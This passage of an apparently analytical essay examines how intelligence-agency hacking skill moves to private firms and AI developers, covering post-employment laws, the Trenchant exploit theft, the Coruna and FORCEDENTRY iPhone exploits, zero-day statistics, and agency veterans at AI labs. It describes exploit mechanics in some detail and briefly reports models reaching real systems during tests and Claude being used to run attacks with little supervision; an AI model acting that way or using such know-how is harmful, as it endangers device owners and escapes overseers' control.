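An agency can waive either ban for up to five years at a time and can renew the waiver. Under Directive 712, the Director of National Intelligence could grant a waiver for one of the six countries only if refusing it would threaten grave harm to US intelligence operations. For any other country, the job had to be necessary to advance national security. In December 2024 Congress gave the decision to the heads of the agencies and replaced both tests with a single requirement that the waiver "will not harm" national security interests. The Department of Energy has adopted the new wording.

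A job with no effect on national security can pass the new test, though it would have failed both old ones. The change also lets each agency decide about its own former staff, whom it knows best but may want to please. Agencies must report their waivers to Congress every quarter and name the employers.

The waiver rules would have mattered a good deal to Raven. The Emirates are not among the six countries, so only the 30-month ban would have applied. Someone who went straight from a covered post to CyberPoint's Raven team would have needed a waiver, because the law also covers indirect employment by a foreign government. The 30-month period pauses while a waiver is in force, so part of that person's ban would still have remained when DarkMatter took over the contract. Someone who had first spent 30 months at an American bank could have joined either company without a waiver.

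Adams joined CyberPoint in 2010 and Baier in 2012, so both had been out of government for at least three years when they moved to DarkMatter. Whether the current law would have stopped them depends on when they left their posts and whether they had been under waivers since then. The law would not have affected Gericke.

A separate law covers former members of the armed forces, whether or not they worked in intelligence. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Former Members of the Armed Forces Accepting Post-service Employment*, they may not do security work for "countries of concern", or for countries that the Secretary of Defense considers to be acting on their behalf. The ban would have covered Gericke only if the Secretary had decided that the Emirates was acting for a country of concern. The penalties are the loss of Pentagon pay, benefits and any security clearance, which may not deter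 someone who left without a pension and earns several times as much abroad.

### What former hackers may still do

Veterans can work for any private company, in the United States or abroad, that no foreign government controls or mostly finances. So they can start a security company, protect a bank, write exploits for an American contractor or join an AI developer, as long as they keep to their secrecy agreements. They can also do non-security work for a foreign government. Section 3073a covers only people who worked for US agencies, so it does not stop a veteran of Unit 8200 or GCHQ from joining a company like DarkMatter.

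Section 3073a does not define "in major part", so a former intelligence employee may not know whether it covers a job at a company with a large state investor. An exploit developer whose employer sells to several governments may be unsure too, because the law also covers indirect work and services. The December 2024 amendment allows agencies to issue written opinions on proposed jobs but does not require them to.

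Sellers of exploits must also judge which export rules apply to their products. The owner of the company that sold DarkMatter its second exploit told Baier that the exploit was EAR99, a category that covers ordinary commercial goods and rarely requires a licence. The State Department's later opinion concerned the finished Karma systems, so it did not settle how to classify an exploit sold on its own.

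Congress may add a further restriction. In 2026 the House intelligence committee added to its annual bill a ten-year ban on lobbying the US government for companies that foreign adversaries control, according to *Rep. Ronny Jackson Advances Key National Security Provisions*, from Jackson's office. The ban would apply to intelligence officials whose appointments needed Senate approval. Jackson's office presents it as a way to keep sensitive expertise from adversaries, but it would hardly affect hackers, because very few of them have ever held such a post.

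### The yearly count that Congress receives

By 31 March each year, the Director of National Intelligence must tell the congressional intelligence committees how many former employees are doing security work for foreign governments. The report breaks the number down by employer, government and kind of service. The director must also certify that, as far as the agencies know, these people are complying with the law, pose no threat to national security and have not taken part in human rights abuses.

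Congress evidently still wants this information. Its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) repealed other intelligence reports, including assessments of the agencies' personnel levels, but left this one in place. The count must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

Publishing the list would give a first idea of whether Raven was unusual. Twenty people at one Emirati company would suggest another Raven, while single advisers scattered across many employers would suggest that foreign governments buy advice more often than whole teams. But the list depends on people reporting themselves, which someone who has decided to break the law is unlikely to do. It also leaves out people whose old posts were not covered and those who joined independent private companies, where most hackers who leave US agencies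 probably go.

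## Exploits built by private contractors, and how some escaped

Some hackers who leave intelligence agencies keep writing exploits for them as contractors. Their work is usually as secret as the agencies' own, but some of it has become public through the prosecution of one contractor's general manager and through code that security researchers captured in use.

### Azimuth, Linchpin Labs and Trenchant

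Former Australian intelligence officers and exploit developers from Five Eyes agencies started Linchpin Labs in 2007, the journalist Kim Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. They used their contacts to sell tools and services to the Australian government and its closest allies. Mark Dowd and John McDonald, leading figures in the search for software flaws, founded another Australian company, Azimuth Security, in 2008. The American defence contractor L3Harris bought both companies in 2018 and merged them into a subsidiary, Trenchant, which sells exploits to intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes countries.

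Linchpin is a clear case of agency hackers taking their skills into business. Azimuth, a small company, may owe more to open research, but it produced the more famous result. In 2016 the FBI had no tool of its own to unlock the iPhone of Syed Rizwan Farook, who had carried out a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, so it used one from Azimuth. It isn't public who at Azimuth built the tool or whether they had worked for an agency.

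The NSA may also have been able to unlock the phone, and Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, explains why it might not have offered. The NSA has its own exploit developers and wants to keep its access to important targets for years, but every use of an exploit risks exposing it. The FBI's cases are often short, its targets are usually less sophisticated, and it may have to defend its methods in court, so the NSA has good reason not to share its exploits with the FBI. Many other agencies also need exploits but are too small to write their own. Uren thinks governments can't realistically do all of this work in-house.

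An agency that buys its tools may not know who it is buying from. In September 2026, US prosecutors charged two leaders of the phone-hacking company Oxygen Forensics with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, alleging that the company hid its Russian ownership to win millions of dollars in government contracts (Starks, 2026, *Phone-hacking company that won U.S. security agency contracts hid Russian ownership*).

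### The theft from Trenchant

Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. In 2008 and 2009, his section checked products such as firewalls and encryption devices for hidden flaws before the government used them on classified networks. This work was defensive, but the skill is also useful for writing exploits. He joined Linchpin Labs in 2016 and became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

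By then Williams had been stealing from Trenchant for more than two years. In April 2022 he used a false name to contact Operation Zero, a Russian broker that sells exploits to the Russian government, among other customers. Over the next three years he signed contracts to sell the broker eight of Trenchant's exploit components for more than $4 million in total, and he collected about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams could see everything on it and copied the code onto a portable device.

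In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams oversaw the company's investigation, and Trenchant fired one of his subordinates. That developer told TechCrunch that colleagues said the company suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser, although he worked only on iPhones and had no access to those exploits. Williams kept selling after he learned that a broker in South Korea was offering code he had sold to the Russians. He sent the eighth component in mid-2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts.

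Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He admitted costing his employer $35 million. The figure appears to be his own estimate, since he had told the FBI that two of the eight components were worth about that much. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* that in May 2026 the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he already owed. Prosecutors have not accused either company of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop.

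Williams could do this with a manager's access and somewhere to put the files, without being a good hacker. Operation Zero received working code without learning how to write it. Earlier, Williams had lawfully taken the skills he learned at ASD to a new employer, Linchpin.

His contracts also show how much an exploit depends on the people who maintain it. Operation Zero promised him extra money for updates, such as a version of an exploit that got around a software maker's fix. He could presumably supply updates only while Trenchant's developers kept writing them and he could steal them. After his arrest, Operation Zero had to maintain the exploits itself or let them go out of date.

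The case is fairly good evidence that Trenchant's developers were skilled. For the first component, Operation Zero agreed to pay $240,000 up front and more once it confirmed that the exploit worked. It then bought seven more, including one priced at $2 million. Prosecutors said the tools could have given the buyer access to millions of devices, though they had an interest in stressing the danger. They have never publicly said which software the tools attacked. Williams's lawyer said that Williams picked the tools least likely to do harm. If so, Trenchant had more dangerous products that he did not take.

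The lawyer also argued that the exploits were commercial products, not classified government tools, and that Trenchant could have sold them to anyone without the government's permission. The Justice Department said they were meant only for the US government and select allies. Both statements could be true if the company chose to limit its customers. The conviction does not settle whether the exploits were classified, because stealing a trade secret is a crime either way. If the lawyer is right, the company's sales policy and internal security were the only safeguards against these tools reaching Russia, and the secrecy laws that bind former agency staff would have had little effect.

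### The Coruna kit

In February 2025, Google researchers captured part of an exploit chain that a surveillance company's customer was using against iPhones. By the end of the year, they had collected the whole kit, which its developers apparently called Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits in five chains, which together cover iPhone software released from September 2019 to December 2023.

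The kit attacks a phone when its owner visits a web page. It identifies the phone's model and software version, picks the exploits that fit, and installs the attacker's software without the owner noticing. It stops if the phone is in Lockdown Mode, an Apple setting for people at high risk of attack. Google matched 12 of the 23 exploits to entries in the public catalogue of software flaws and found none for the other 11, although it warns that some matches may change. The most advanced exploits use techniques that nobody had published, so the developers knew a good deal beyond what was in open research.

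Google saw three groups use the Coruna kit in 2025. The surveillance company's customer used it in highly targeted operations. In the summer, suspected Russian spies hid it in many hacked Ukrainian websites and attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. At the end of the year, Chinese criminals put it on many fake websites, mostly about finance, and attacked vulnerable iPhones anywhere.

Apple had already fixed all the flaws by the time Google saw anyone exploit them with Coruna, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). The kit would therefore be useless to a spy agency whose target keeps a phone up to date, but thieves can still use it on people who don't. Google believes there is an active market in "second hand" zero-days, which would let a first owner sell exploits that no longer work on the best-protected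 phones.

The kit was first-rate, but the criminals who acquired it were much less careful than its developers about keeping it hidden. They added code that searches an infected phone for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. This code writes its log messages in Chinese, and some include emojis and are worded in a way that made Google suspect a language model had written them. At least once, the criminals put the developers' debug version of the kit online, which exposed all the exploits and their internal code names. A certified NSA operator would be unlikely to make that mistake.

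But people can also learn methods from code. Coruna's developers explained at least part of their craft in extensive comments, which Google judged to be in native English, and wrote reusable modules for getting around the iPhone's defences. Google warns that several groups can now combine these techniques with newly discovered flaws. They would still need someone able to find the flaws, but that person would have far less to work out.

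### Who made Coruna

Google does not name a maker and says it is unclear how the kit spread.

The Russian security company Kaspersky has established part of Coruna's history. In 2023, Kaspersky discovered that someone had been using four zero-day flaws to spy on dozens of its employees through their iPhones, a campaign it called Operation Triangulation. Two of those flaws also appear in Coruna, but this was weak evidence of a connection at first, because details of the flaws had long been public and other researchers had written exploits for them.

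Kaspersky therefore downloaded Coruna from links that still worked and compared the code. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) reports that the kit contains five exploits for the kernel, the core of the phone's operating system, and that all five share the same underlying code. One is an updated version of the exploit used in Operation Triangulation. The updated version checks for processors that Apple released months after fixing the flaws the exploit relies on, which makes sense only if the developers kept working on the shared code and then rebuilt the old exploit along with the new ones. Kaspersky (2026) later said it was confident that the same author had created both sets of kernel exploits. Kaspersky was a victim of Operation Triangulation and might want to blame a Western government, but it doesn't name a maker, and anyone with samples of both sets can check its comparison.

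Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone-security company iVerify, told Wired that Coruna was very likely a US government tool. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that the kit is sophisticated, must have cost millions of dollars to develop, and resembles other modules publicly attributed to the US government. iVerify also thinks English speakers wrote it. The language is weak evidence, because the developers could equally be British or Australian. The resemblance is better evidence, but it depends on the earlier attributions being correct.

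Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch, more specifically, that Trenchant had developed Coruna, at least in part. Both knew the company's iPhone tools well enough to be able to recognise its work, but they spoke anonymously, and nobody outside the company can check what they said. Schneier takes TechCrunch's report to mean that Coruna is definitely American. However, in the passage that Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* quotes, TechCrunch wrote only that L3Harris had "likely" designed the tools.

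Cole and the former employees could all be right, since a tool that Trenchant wrote for American agencies would look like a US government tool. More likely than not, Trenchant built at least part of Coruna. If so, the shared code means a private contractor probably also wrote part of what some government used against Kaspersky.

The evidence that Williams sold Coruna to the Russians is weaker. The timing fits, because he sold code to Operation Zero from 2022 to 2025, and suspected Russian spies were using Coruna by the summer of 2025. The South Korean broker shows that his code could travel further, perhaps to Chinese criminals. But nobody has publicly linked any of the eight components to Coruna. Trenchant sold some products as sets and others in pieces, so the eight components could include a kit of 23 exploits. They could also have nothing to do with iPhones.

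The first user Google saw is also hard to identify. If the surveillance company was Trenchant, its customer was probably an allied government using the kit as intended. If it was another company, the kit had already left Trenchant by February 2025. Williams's sales could explain that, but so could another theft or a government losing control of its copy.

### NSO Group and FORCEDENTRY

There is much less doubt about who was behind FORCEDENTRY, a zero-click exploit that arrived through Apple's iMessage. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, found it on a Saudi activist's phone and attributed it to NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus. NSO's customers were using it by February 2021, and Apple fixed the flaw that September.

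Beer and Groß (2021), two researchers at Google's Project Zero, analyzed a sample with help from Apple. They found that the attack began with a message containing a PDF disguised as a GIF, the format for short looping animations. Apple's software detected the file's true format despite the label and opened it before the phone displayed the message. The PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a format from the 1990s that office scanners used to compress black-and-white documents. The software that read such images could miscalculate how much memory it needed, so a specially made image could write data outside the space reserved for it.

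The attacker still had to find the right places in the phone's memory, which takes arithmetic. A web page can do arithmetic in JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run, but an image format has no such language. JBIG2 can, however, combine parts of a picture using simple logical operations, such as making a dot black only if two other dots are both black. Every computer works by combining operations of this kind. FORCEDENTRY used more than 70,000 JBIG2 commands to build a small computer inside the image, and this computer searched the phone's memory and prepared the next stage of the attack.

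Beer and Groß called FORCEDENTRY one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had ever seen, and said NSO's abilities rivalled those previously thought limited to a handful of states. This is the best expert judgement available on private exploit-writing, because both men analyse such code for a living and examined this exploit directly. But they were comparing it with exploits that someone had caught. FORCEDENTRY built a virtual computer out of an image file, which an attacker who knew an easier way into an iPhone would have had no reason to do. The NSA may have had better exploits, or less ingenious ones that worked just as well.

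O’Cearbhaill and Marczak (2022), in *Exploit archaeology*, used traces left on infected phones to reconstruct NSO's record. Their organisations, Amnesty International and Citizen Lab, had examined more than 1,000 devices between them. They identified six zero-click exploits that NSO's customers had used against iPhones since 2017, covering every major version from iOS 10 to iOS 14. NSO was using such attacks at least two years before anyone published research on attacking iMessage this way.

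NSO's customers also seem to have gone up to eight months at a time without a zero-click exploit for the latest iPhones, and to have relied instead on sending links that the target had to tap. O'Cearbhaill and Marczak think that Project Zero may have caused one disruption in 2019, when its research into iMessage apparently found a flaw that NSO was using. If they are right, two private teams had found the same flaw independently. The gaps may look longer than they were, because the researchers could only date attacks on phones they had examined. Even so, a leading company with a reported 700 employees could not always guarantee its main product. It isn't publicly known whether the NSA has the same problem.

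The United States severely restricted American companies' business with NSO in November 2021, but NSO still found new ways to break into phones. In September 2023, Citizen Lab found another of its zero-click exploit chains on the phone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. The chain worked on the latest iPhone software, according to *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025). NSO could therefore replace a valuable exploit after losing it, which takes either a strong permanent team or reliable suppliers.

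It is much harder to tell how much of this came from Israeli intelligence, where NSO's founders had served, because the captured code shows what NSO could sell but doesn't show who wrote it or where they learned how.

### Zero-days in Google's count

Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers are known to have used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). For the first time, Google attributed more of the 2025 zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking tools or services to governments, than to states' own espionage groups, though it could attribute fewer than half of the total. The breakdown below combines Google's figures with those in The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) and Computer Weekly's *Spyware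 suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026).

| Who used the zero-day in 2025 | Firm attributions | Firm and likely attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance vendors and their customers | 15 | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 12 | 15 |
| Financially motivated criminals | Not stated separately | 9 |
| Unknown | | 48 |

The vendors lead the states by only three cases, and 48 cases have no known user. That lead also depends on which cases were found that year. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025, and another five in 2025 would have put the states ahead.

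The longer trend is more convincing. In the Project Zero data that DeSombre and colleagues examined in 2021, private companies accounted for about a fifth of the attributed zero-days. In 2025 their share was 18 of 42, or 43%. The two lists may define vendors differently, but the difference is large, and Charrier and colleagues describe a steady rise over several years.

The count does not measure skill very well. It covers individual flaws rather than finished tools, and a phone exploit chain may use three or more flaws, so the vendors' 18 could amount to only a few working products. But the vendors' average flaw may well have been harder to exploit, because vendors concentrate on phones and browsers, which have strong defences. State groups put just over half of their effort into equipment such as firewalls and routers, where an attacker can often exploit a basic programming mistake.

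The comparison also leaves out the states with the most secretive agencies. At least 10 of the 15 state cases involved groups that Google linked to China, and The Record also mentions Russia and the United Arab Emirates. If the NSA used zero-days in 2025, they are probably among the 48 unknown cases or missing from the list. The count can therefore show that private vendors match the state hackers who get caught, but not that they match the NSA or GCHQ.

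### Where the line between state and private tools runs

Governments use most of the vendors' zero-days. Clement Lecigne, a Google engineer who worked on the count, told The Record that the vendors Google tracks sell mainly to nation-states. When a company writes an exploit and a spy agency uses it, both sides of the supposed gap in tools have the same exploit. This is also true of whatever Trenchant sells to the Five Eyes and of the zero-click exploits that Project Raven bought from American companies. O'Cearbhaill and Marczak, drawing on press reports, identify one of those companies as Accuvant.

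Access to these tools depends more on being able to buy them than on technical skill. Beer and Groß describe NSO's business as "pay-to-play" for states that could not build such tools themselves. A government with no good exploit writers can get a first-rate iPhone exploit if it has the money and a willing seller. A skilled security engineer at a bank has neither, and may know no more about that exploit than its victims do.

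This arrangement goes back at least to 2007 and 2008, when Linchpin and Azimuth started, and state and private tools have never been fully separate since. Contractors supplied some of that period's impressive private exploits to the agencies, so not all of them are evidence that outsiders were catching up.

Agencies such as the NSA still write their own exploits. EternalBlue, the NSA exploit behind the WannaCry attacks, was valuable in 2017 partly because the private sector had not found the flaw first. A purchased iPhone exploit chain also doesn't include TAO's custom implants or its knowledge of how to hide them. Nobody outside the NSA can tell whether its best exploits are better than those on sale, or by how much.

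Brokers' advertised prices suggest that the ability to write the best exploits is still uncommon. In August 2017 the broker Zerodium offered up to $1.5 million for a zero-click iPhone chain. In September 2023 Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for some phone exploits. These offers are partly publicity and come from brokers with different customers. Phones have also become harder to attack, and more governments want to get into them. But if many people had learned to write such exploits, competition should have held the price down.

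Contractors' tools mostly reach other private experts when somebody captures them. Apple fixed the flaw behind FORCEDENTRY after Citizen Lab captured the exploit, and Beer and Groß then publicly explained how it worked. Researchers learned even more from Coruna because its last known users left the code on public websites, in one case with the developers' own names for every exploit. If Coruna had stayed with its first customers, Google might have only the fragments it captured in February 2025.

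## Agency veterans at AI developers and evaluators

There are plenty of names and job titles for agency veterans at AI developers, but little information about what these people can do. Captured code has the opposite limitation, since it shows skill but rarely identity. A "former NSA" employee may have broken into foreign networks, commanded the people who did, or maintained the agency's own computers. The moves are useful evidence only after one sorts them by the work each person does now.

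Press coverage tends to group former agency hackers with former agency chiefs. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) reports that AI companies are increasingly poaching former chiefs, who can win government contracts and reassure the administration. Neither task requires experience writing exploits.

### Finding flaws and testing models

Dave Aitel is the clearest case of an NSA veteran doing technical security work at an AI developer. He was an NSA computer scientist and founded and led the security company Immunity before joining OpenAI in 2024, according to Lawfare's *Dave Aitel*. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* lists him as one of eight contributors to Aardvark, an AI agent that looks for flaws in software. OpenAI has since renamed it Codex Security.

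Aardvark first reads all of a project's code and works out what the software needs to protect. It then checks each new change to the code against that analysis. When it finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger it in an isolated environment to rule out false alarms, and it proposes a fix for a person to review. In a test on selected projects, it found 92% of the known and planted flaws. Ten of the flaws it found in open-source software have entries in the public catalogue.

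Many older tools feed a program large amounts of random input or check whether it contains components with known flaws. Aardvark instead reads the code and reasons about where a mistake might be, much as a human researcher would. An experienced flaw-finder could help build such a system by telling a promising lead from a dead end. But people can also acquire this tacit knowledge at hacking contests, and OpenAI says it has benefited from "decades of open research". Private experts were already strong at finding flaws in code, which is only one part of hacking. Aardvark also works from source code, whereas an agency attacking a foreign firewall often has only the finished program.

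OpenAI hired Aitel after he had left the NSA and established himself as a private researcher, so it is hard to say how much of his skill came from the NSA. Other veterans may well have taken the same route, since AI developers have been large employers for only a few years.

A veteran's judgement could spread further from an AI developer than from a bank. Bomb designers passed on their craft to the people who worked beside them, but a hacker at an AI developer can rate a model's attempts as good or bad, and the developer can train the model on those ratings even if the hacker can't explain them. Every customer would then get some benefit from the hacker's judgement. OpenAI has not said that it trained Aardvark this way. If a developer did, secrecy rules would be hard to apply, because a government reviewer who can find a secret in a memoir would struggle to find one in ten thousand ratings.

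Agency veterans may have had more influence through Irregular, an Israeli company that Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023. It builds simulated networks and attack exercises in which AI developers and governments can test models. Calcalist's *The Israeli startup testing the limits of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta’s models* reports that both founders come from elite Israeli technology units, including Units 81 and 8200. In 2023 they approached the leading AI companies and offered to work on those companies' hardest security problems before charging anything. Irregular's customers now include OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government. In 2025 Anthropic used the company, then called Pattern Labs, for cyber evaluations of its Claude 4 models.

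Irregular's success is as hard to attribute to the army as that of other Israeli security companies. Lahav started working in the technology industry at 14 and later took a master's degree in bioinformatics. Nevo had already founded and sold a company. Both are former world champions in academic debating, which Calcalist credits with shaping their approach to security. Contacts may also have helped, since Assaf Rappaport, the Unit 81 veteran who co-founded Wiz, was among the investors when Irregular raised about $80 million in 2025.

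Still, Irregular shows how a few people can shape a field's idea of a realistic attack. All of its customers get better tests if its founders know how a competent state hacker behaves, but they also share any blind spot the founders have. The customers have already shared one kind of problem, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that configuration errors during tests had let models reach real systems.

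Anthropic's Frontier Red Team includes Keane Lucas, a former cyberspace operations officer in the US Air Force. The armed forces need people both to defend their own networks and to break into others. Lucas then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University on using machine learning to detect malware, according to InfoconDB's *Keane Lucas*. His doctorate may be as useful as his military service for testing how well a language model hacks.

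### Directors and advisers

Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he stepped down as head of the NSA and Cyber Command. OpenAI (2024) presented the appointment as a sign of cybersecurity's growing importance to the company. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which advises on critical decisions about OpenAI's projects.

The committee's work includes checking whether a model is fit to launch. According to OpenAI, the committee reviewed the launch criteria and safety test results for o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. Its advice should carry some weight, because the company promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 to prioritize decisions about safety and security, Fortune (2025) reported.

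Nakasone can do this work without knowing how to write an exploit, because when he left the NSA in early 2024 he knew what it and its rivals had achieved inside foreign networks. Private experts find that part of the gap hardest to close. If a test suggested that a model could do something new, he might recognise it as something several governments had done for years. On the three-year half-life assumed earlier for hacking methods, about half of what he knew would still be current at the end of 2026.

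But he is not allowed to tell the rest of the committee anything classified. He can ask for another test, or vote against a launch, without giving his full reasons. His knowledge of an agency's results can therefore influence the company's decision even though its engineers learn nothing from it.

Rob Joyce, the former head of TAO, is the adviser with the closest connection to the NSA's hacking. OpenAI (2024) said that he already advised the company on security and that the committee would consult him. He served at the NSA for more than 34 years, finishing as its director of cybersecurity, according to his Aspen Security Forum biography. His experience could help OpenAI understand how a state would try to break into its network.

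It isn't clear how much time Joyce gives OpenAI. The same biography lists roles with Nokia, Microsoft, PwC, the security company BlueVoyant and the investment firm DataTribe, among others. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many outside experts the committee would use. OpenAI had named only Joyce and John Carlin, a former Justice Department official.

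Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025. Its members include former NSA cybersecurity chief Dave Luber, former CIA deputy director David Cohen and former senator Roy Blunt. Luber's experience is directly relevant to protecting Anthropic from foreign hackers, while Blunt is more likely to help it deal with the federal government.

In November 2026, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as senior counselor for national security modernization, a role that had still less to do with hacking. OpenAI says the job is to advise on how AI can strengthen national security and to help its teams understand what governments need.

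### Catching spies

The largest published hiring numbers are for counterintelligence. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia had hired 16, bringing the total for the three companies to 71.

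Revelio sorted these people by their new job rather than their previous employer, so a former bank fraud investigator would count the same as a former CIA officer. Some of the 71 may also not have started work. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, describes the figures as recruitment, which could include unfilled posts.

In late November, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching the company's own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report, which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans and did not give the number of hires. OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

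Most of this work requires little hacking skill. OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator to run months-long cases using logs, access records and interviews, and to check suppliers for hidden risks. Huxiu reports that the job required eight years' experience and a US security clearance. At Anthropic, people working on internal risk conduct sensitive interviews with staff.

The threat-intelligence engineer job that Anthropic advertised is closer to hacking. The engineer tracks groups that attack AI developers and cloud servers, and reverse-engineers their malware. A former NSA analyst might be very good at this. Some of the 33 people at Anthropic may therefore know a lot about how states hack, but it isn't possible to tell how many.

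The job adverts also suggest what the companies want from a government background. OpenAI does not ask for intelligence experience in its listing for someone to attack its own products, but it requires a security clearance in its listing for someone to catch spies. A person with a clearance can receive classified warnings from the government, which a hacker from a private company cannot, however skilled.

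The companies have good reason to worry about spies. In October 2026 authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for planting a listening device in a company conference room, and the Justice Department alleged the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. In December the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below the third level of a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*.

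Companies would hire spy-catchers for these reasons even if private hackers had caught up with the NSA long ago. The increase from 14 to 33 at Anthropic is evidence of how much foreign governments want its secrets, but it is almost no evidence about whether agency hacking methods have reached AI developers.

### A GCHQ official at the UK AI Security Institute

Adam Beaumont became interim director of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government, in 2025. Until then he was GCHQ's chief AI officer. The government's official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, also mentions that he led an AI research lab and provided crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents, but it doesn't mention any hacking work.

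In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. The baseline for state attackers' abilities is secret, but stronger partnerships could help AISI establish it, because staff with the right clearances can ask GCHQ what its hackers can already do.

Beaumont, who remained in government service throughout, returned to GCHQ in 2026 after about a year of seeing what the newest models could do. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a long-standing government adviser on technology who helped set up the institute and once founded a start-up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. British and American officials have agreed to exchange staff between AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

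AI developers may be sending expertise to the agencies as well. An anonymous source told the Financial Times that Anthropic had sent engineers to the NSA to help it adopt Mythos, a model especially good at finding software flaws. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* notes that the Pentagon had banned Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" in March 2026. Small Wars Journal reports that the company had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that it was unconfirmed whether the NSA was using Mythos for attacks.

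If the report is right, the NSA now has help from the people who built the model and can combine the model with unpublished methods and tools that private experts using it lack. Movement between agencies and AI developers could then widen the gap between the NSA and private experts in some areas, even as former NSA staff take their skills out of the agency.

### Security leaders from outside the agencies

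Several heads of security at AI developers built their careers at technology companies. Hill reports in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Vitaly Gudanets, Anthropic's chief information security officer, held the same post at Netflix for nearly four years after more than a decade at Google. Jason Clinton, his predecessor at Anthropic, became his deputy.

Clint Gibler leads OpenAI's cyber work, and CyberWire's *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026) gives his title as Cyber Lead. He came from Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in source code. In *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*, an edition of his security newsletter tl;dr sec, Gibler wrote that he had not been looking for a job when an OpenAI recruiter contacted him. Mike Aiello, who had run security at Goldman Sachs and worked on security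 products at Google, joined alongside him.

Meta hired a group of people who already worked together at Virtue AI, an AI security company. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) describes this as the latest case of a developer hiring a team without buying the whole business. Project Raven showed how much experience a team can bring when its members move together, and Meta's hires brought experience in securing AI products.

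Jacob Klein of Anthropic is known publicly for open research. With Kyla Guru and Alex Moix, he studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned during one year for using its Claude models in cyber operations. According to tl;dr sec, they sorted 13,873 malicious actions into 482 known techniques. The most dangerous users stood out because they had built software that let Claude carry out a whole attack, from reconnaissance to data theft, with little supervision. They did not stand out for their technical sophistication or the number of techniques they used.

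That study uses data that an intelligence agency would not normally have. Anthropic can see what people ask its models to do, including attacks that fail or that no victim reports. AI developers are building their own knowledge of how attackers work. They don't need agency veterans for that, although someone who has run intrusions might notice things in the data that others miss.

AI developers seem to have been happy to fill top security jobs with people from Netflix, Google and Semgrep, which suggests that agency training isn't essential for protecting them. If it were, one would expect companies that pay this well to have put agency veterans in most of those jobs. But a head of security spends much of the day managing people and budgets, so these appointments are weaker evidence about who does the technical work further down. Published career histories can also omit secret government work.

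### How many former operators have moved

The public record contains no confirmed former operator at an AI developer or evaluator. It includes people who worked for hacking agencies and one who ran the NSA's hacking unit, but the sources don't show that any of them was certified to carry out live intrusions. The table lists what is known about the people who come closest and two others whose titles might suggest a hacking background.

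| Who | Published background | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Dave Aitel, OpenAI | NSA computer scientist | Whether he carried out intrusions or built tools for them |
| Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, Irregular | Israeli technology units, including 81 and 8200 | Who served in which unit, and in what job |
| Keane Lucas, Anthropic | Air Force cyberspace operations officer | Whether the work was attack or defence |
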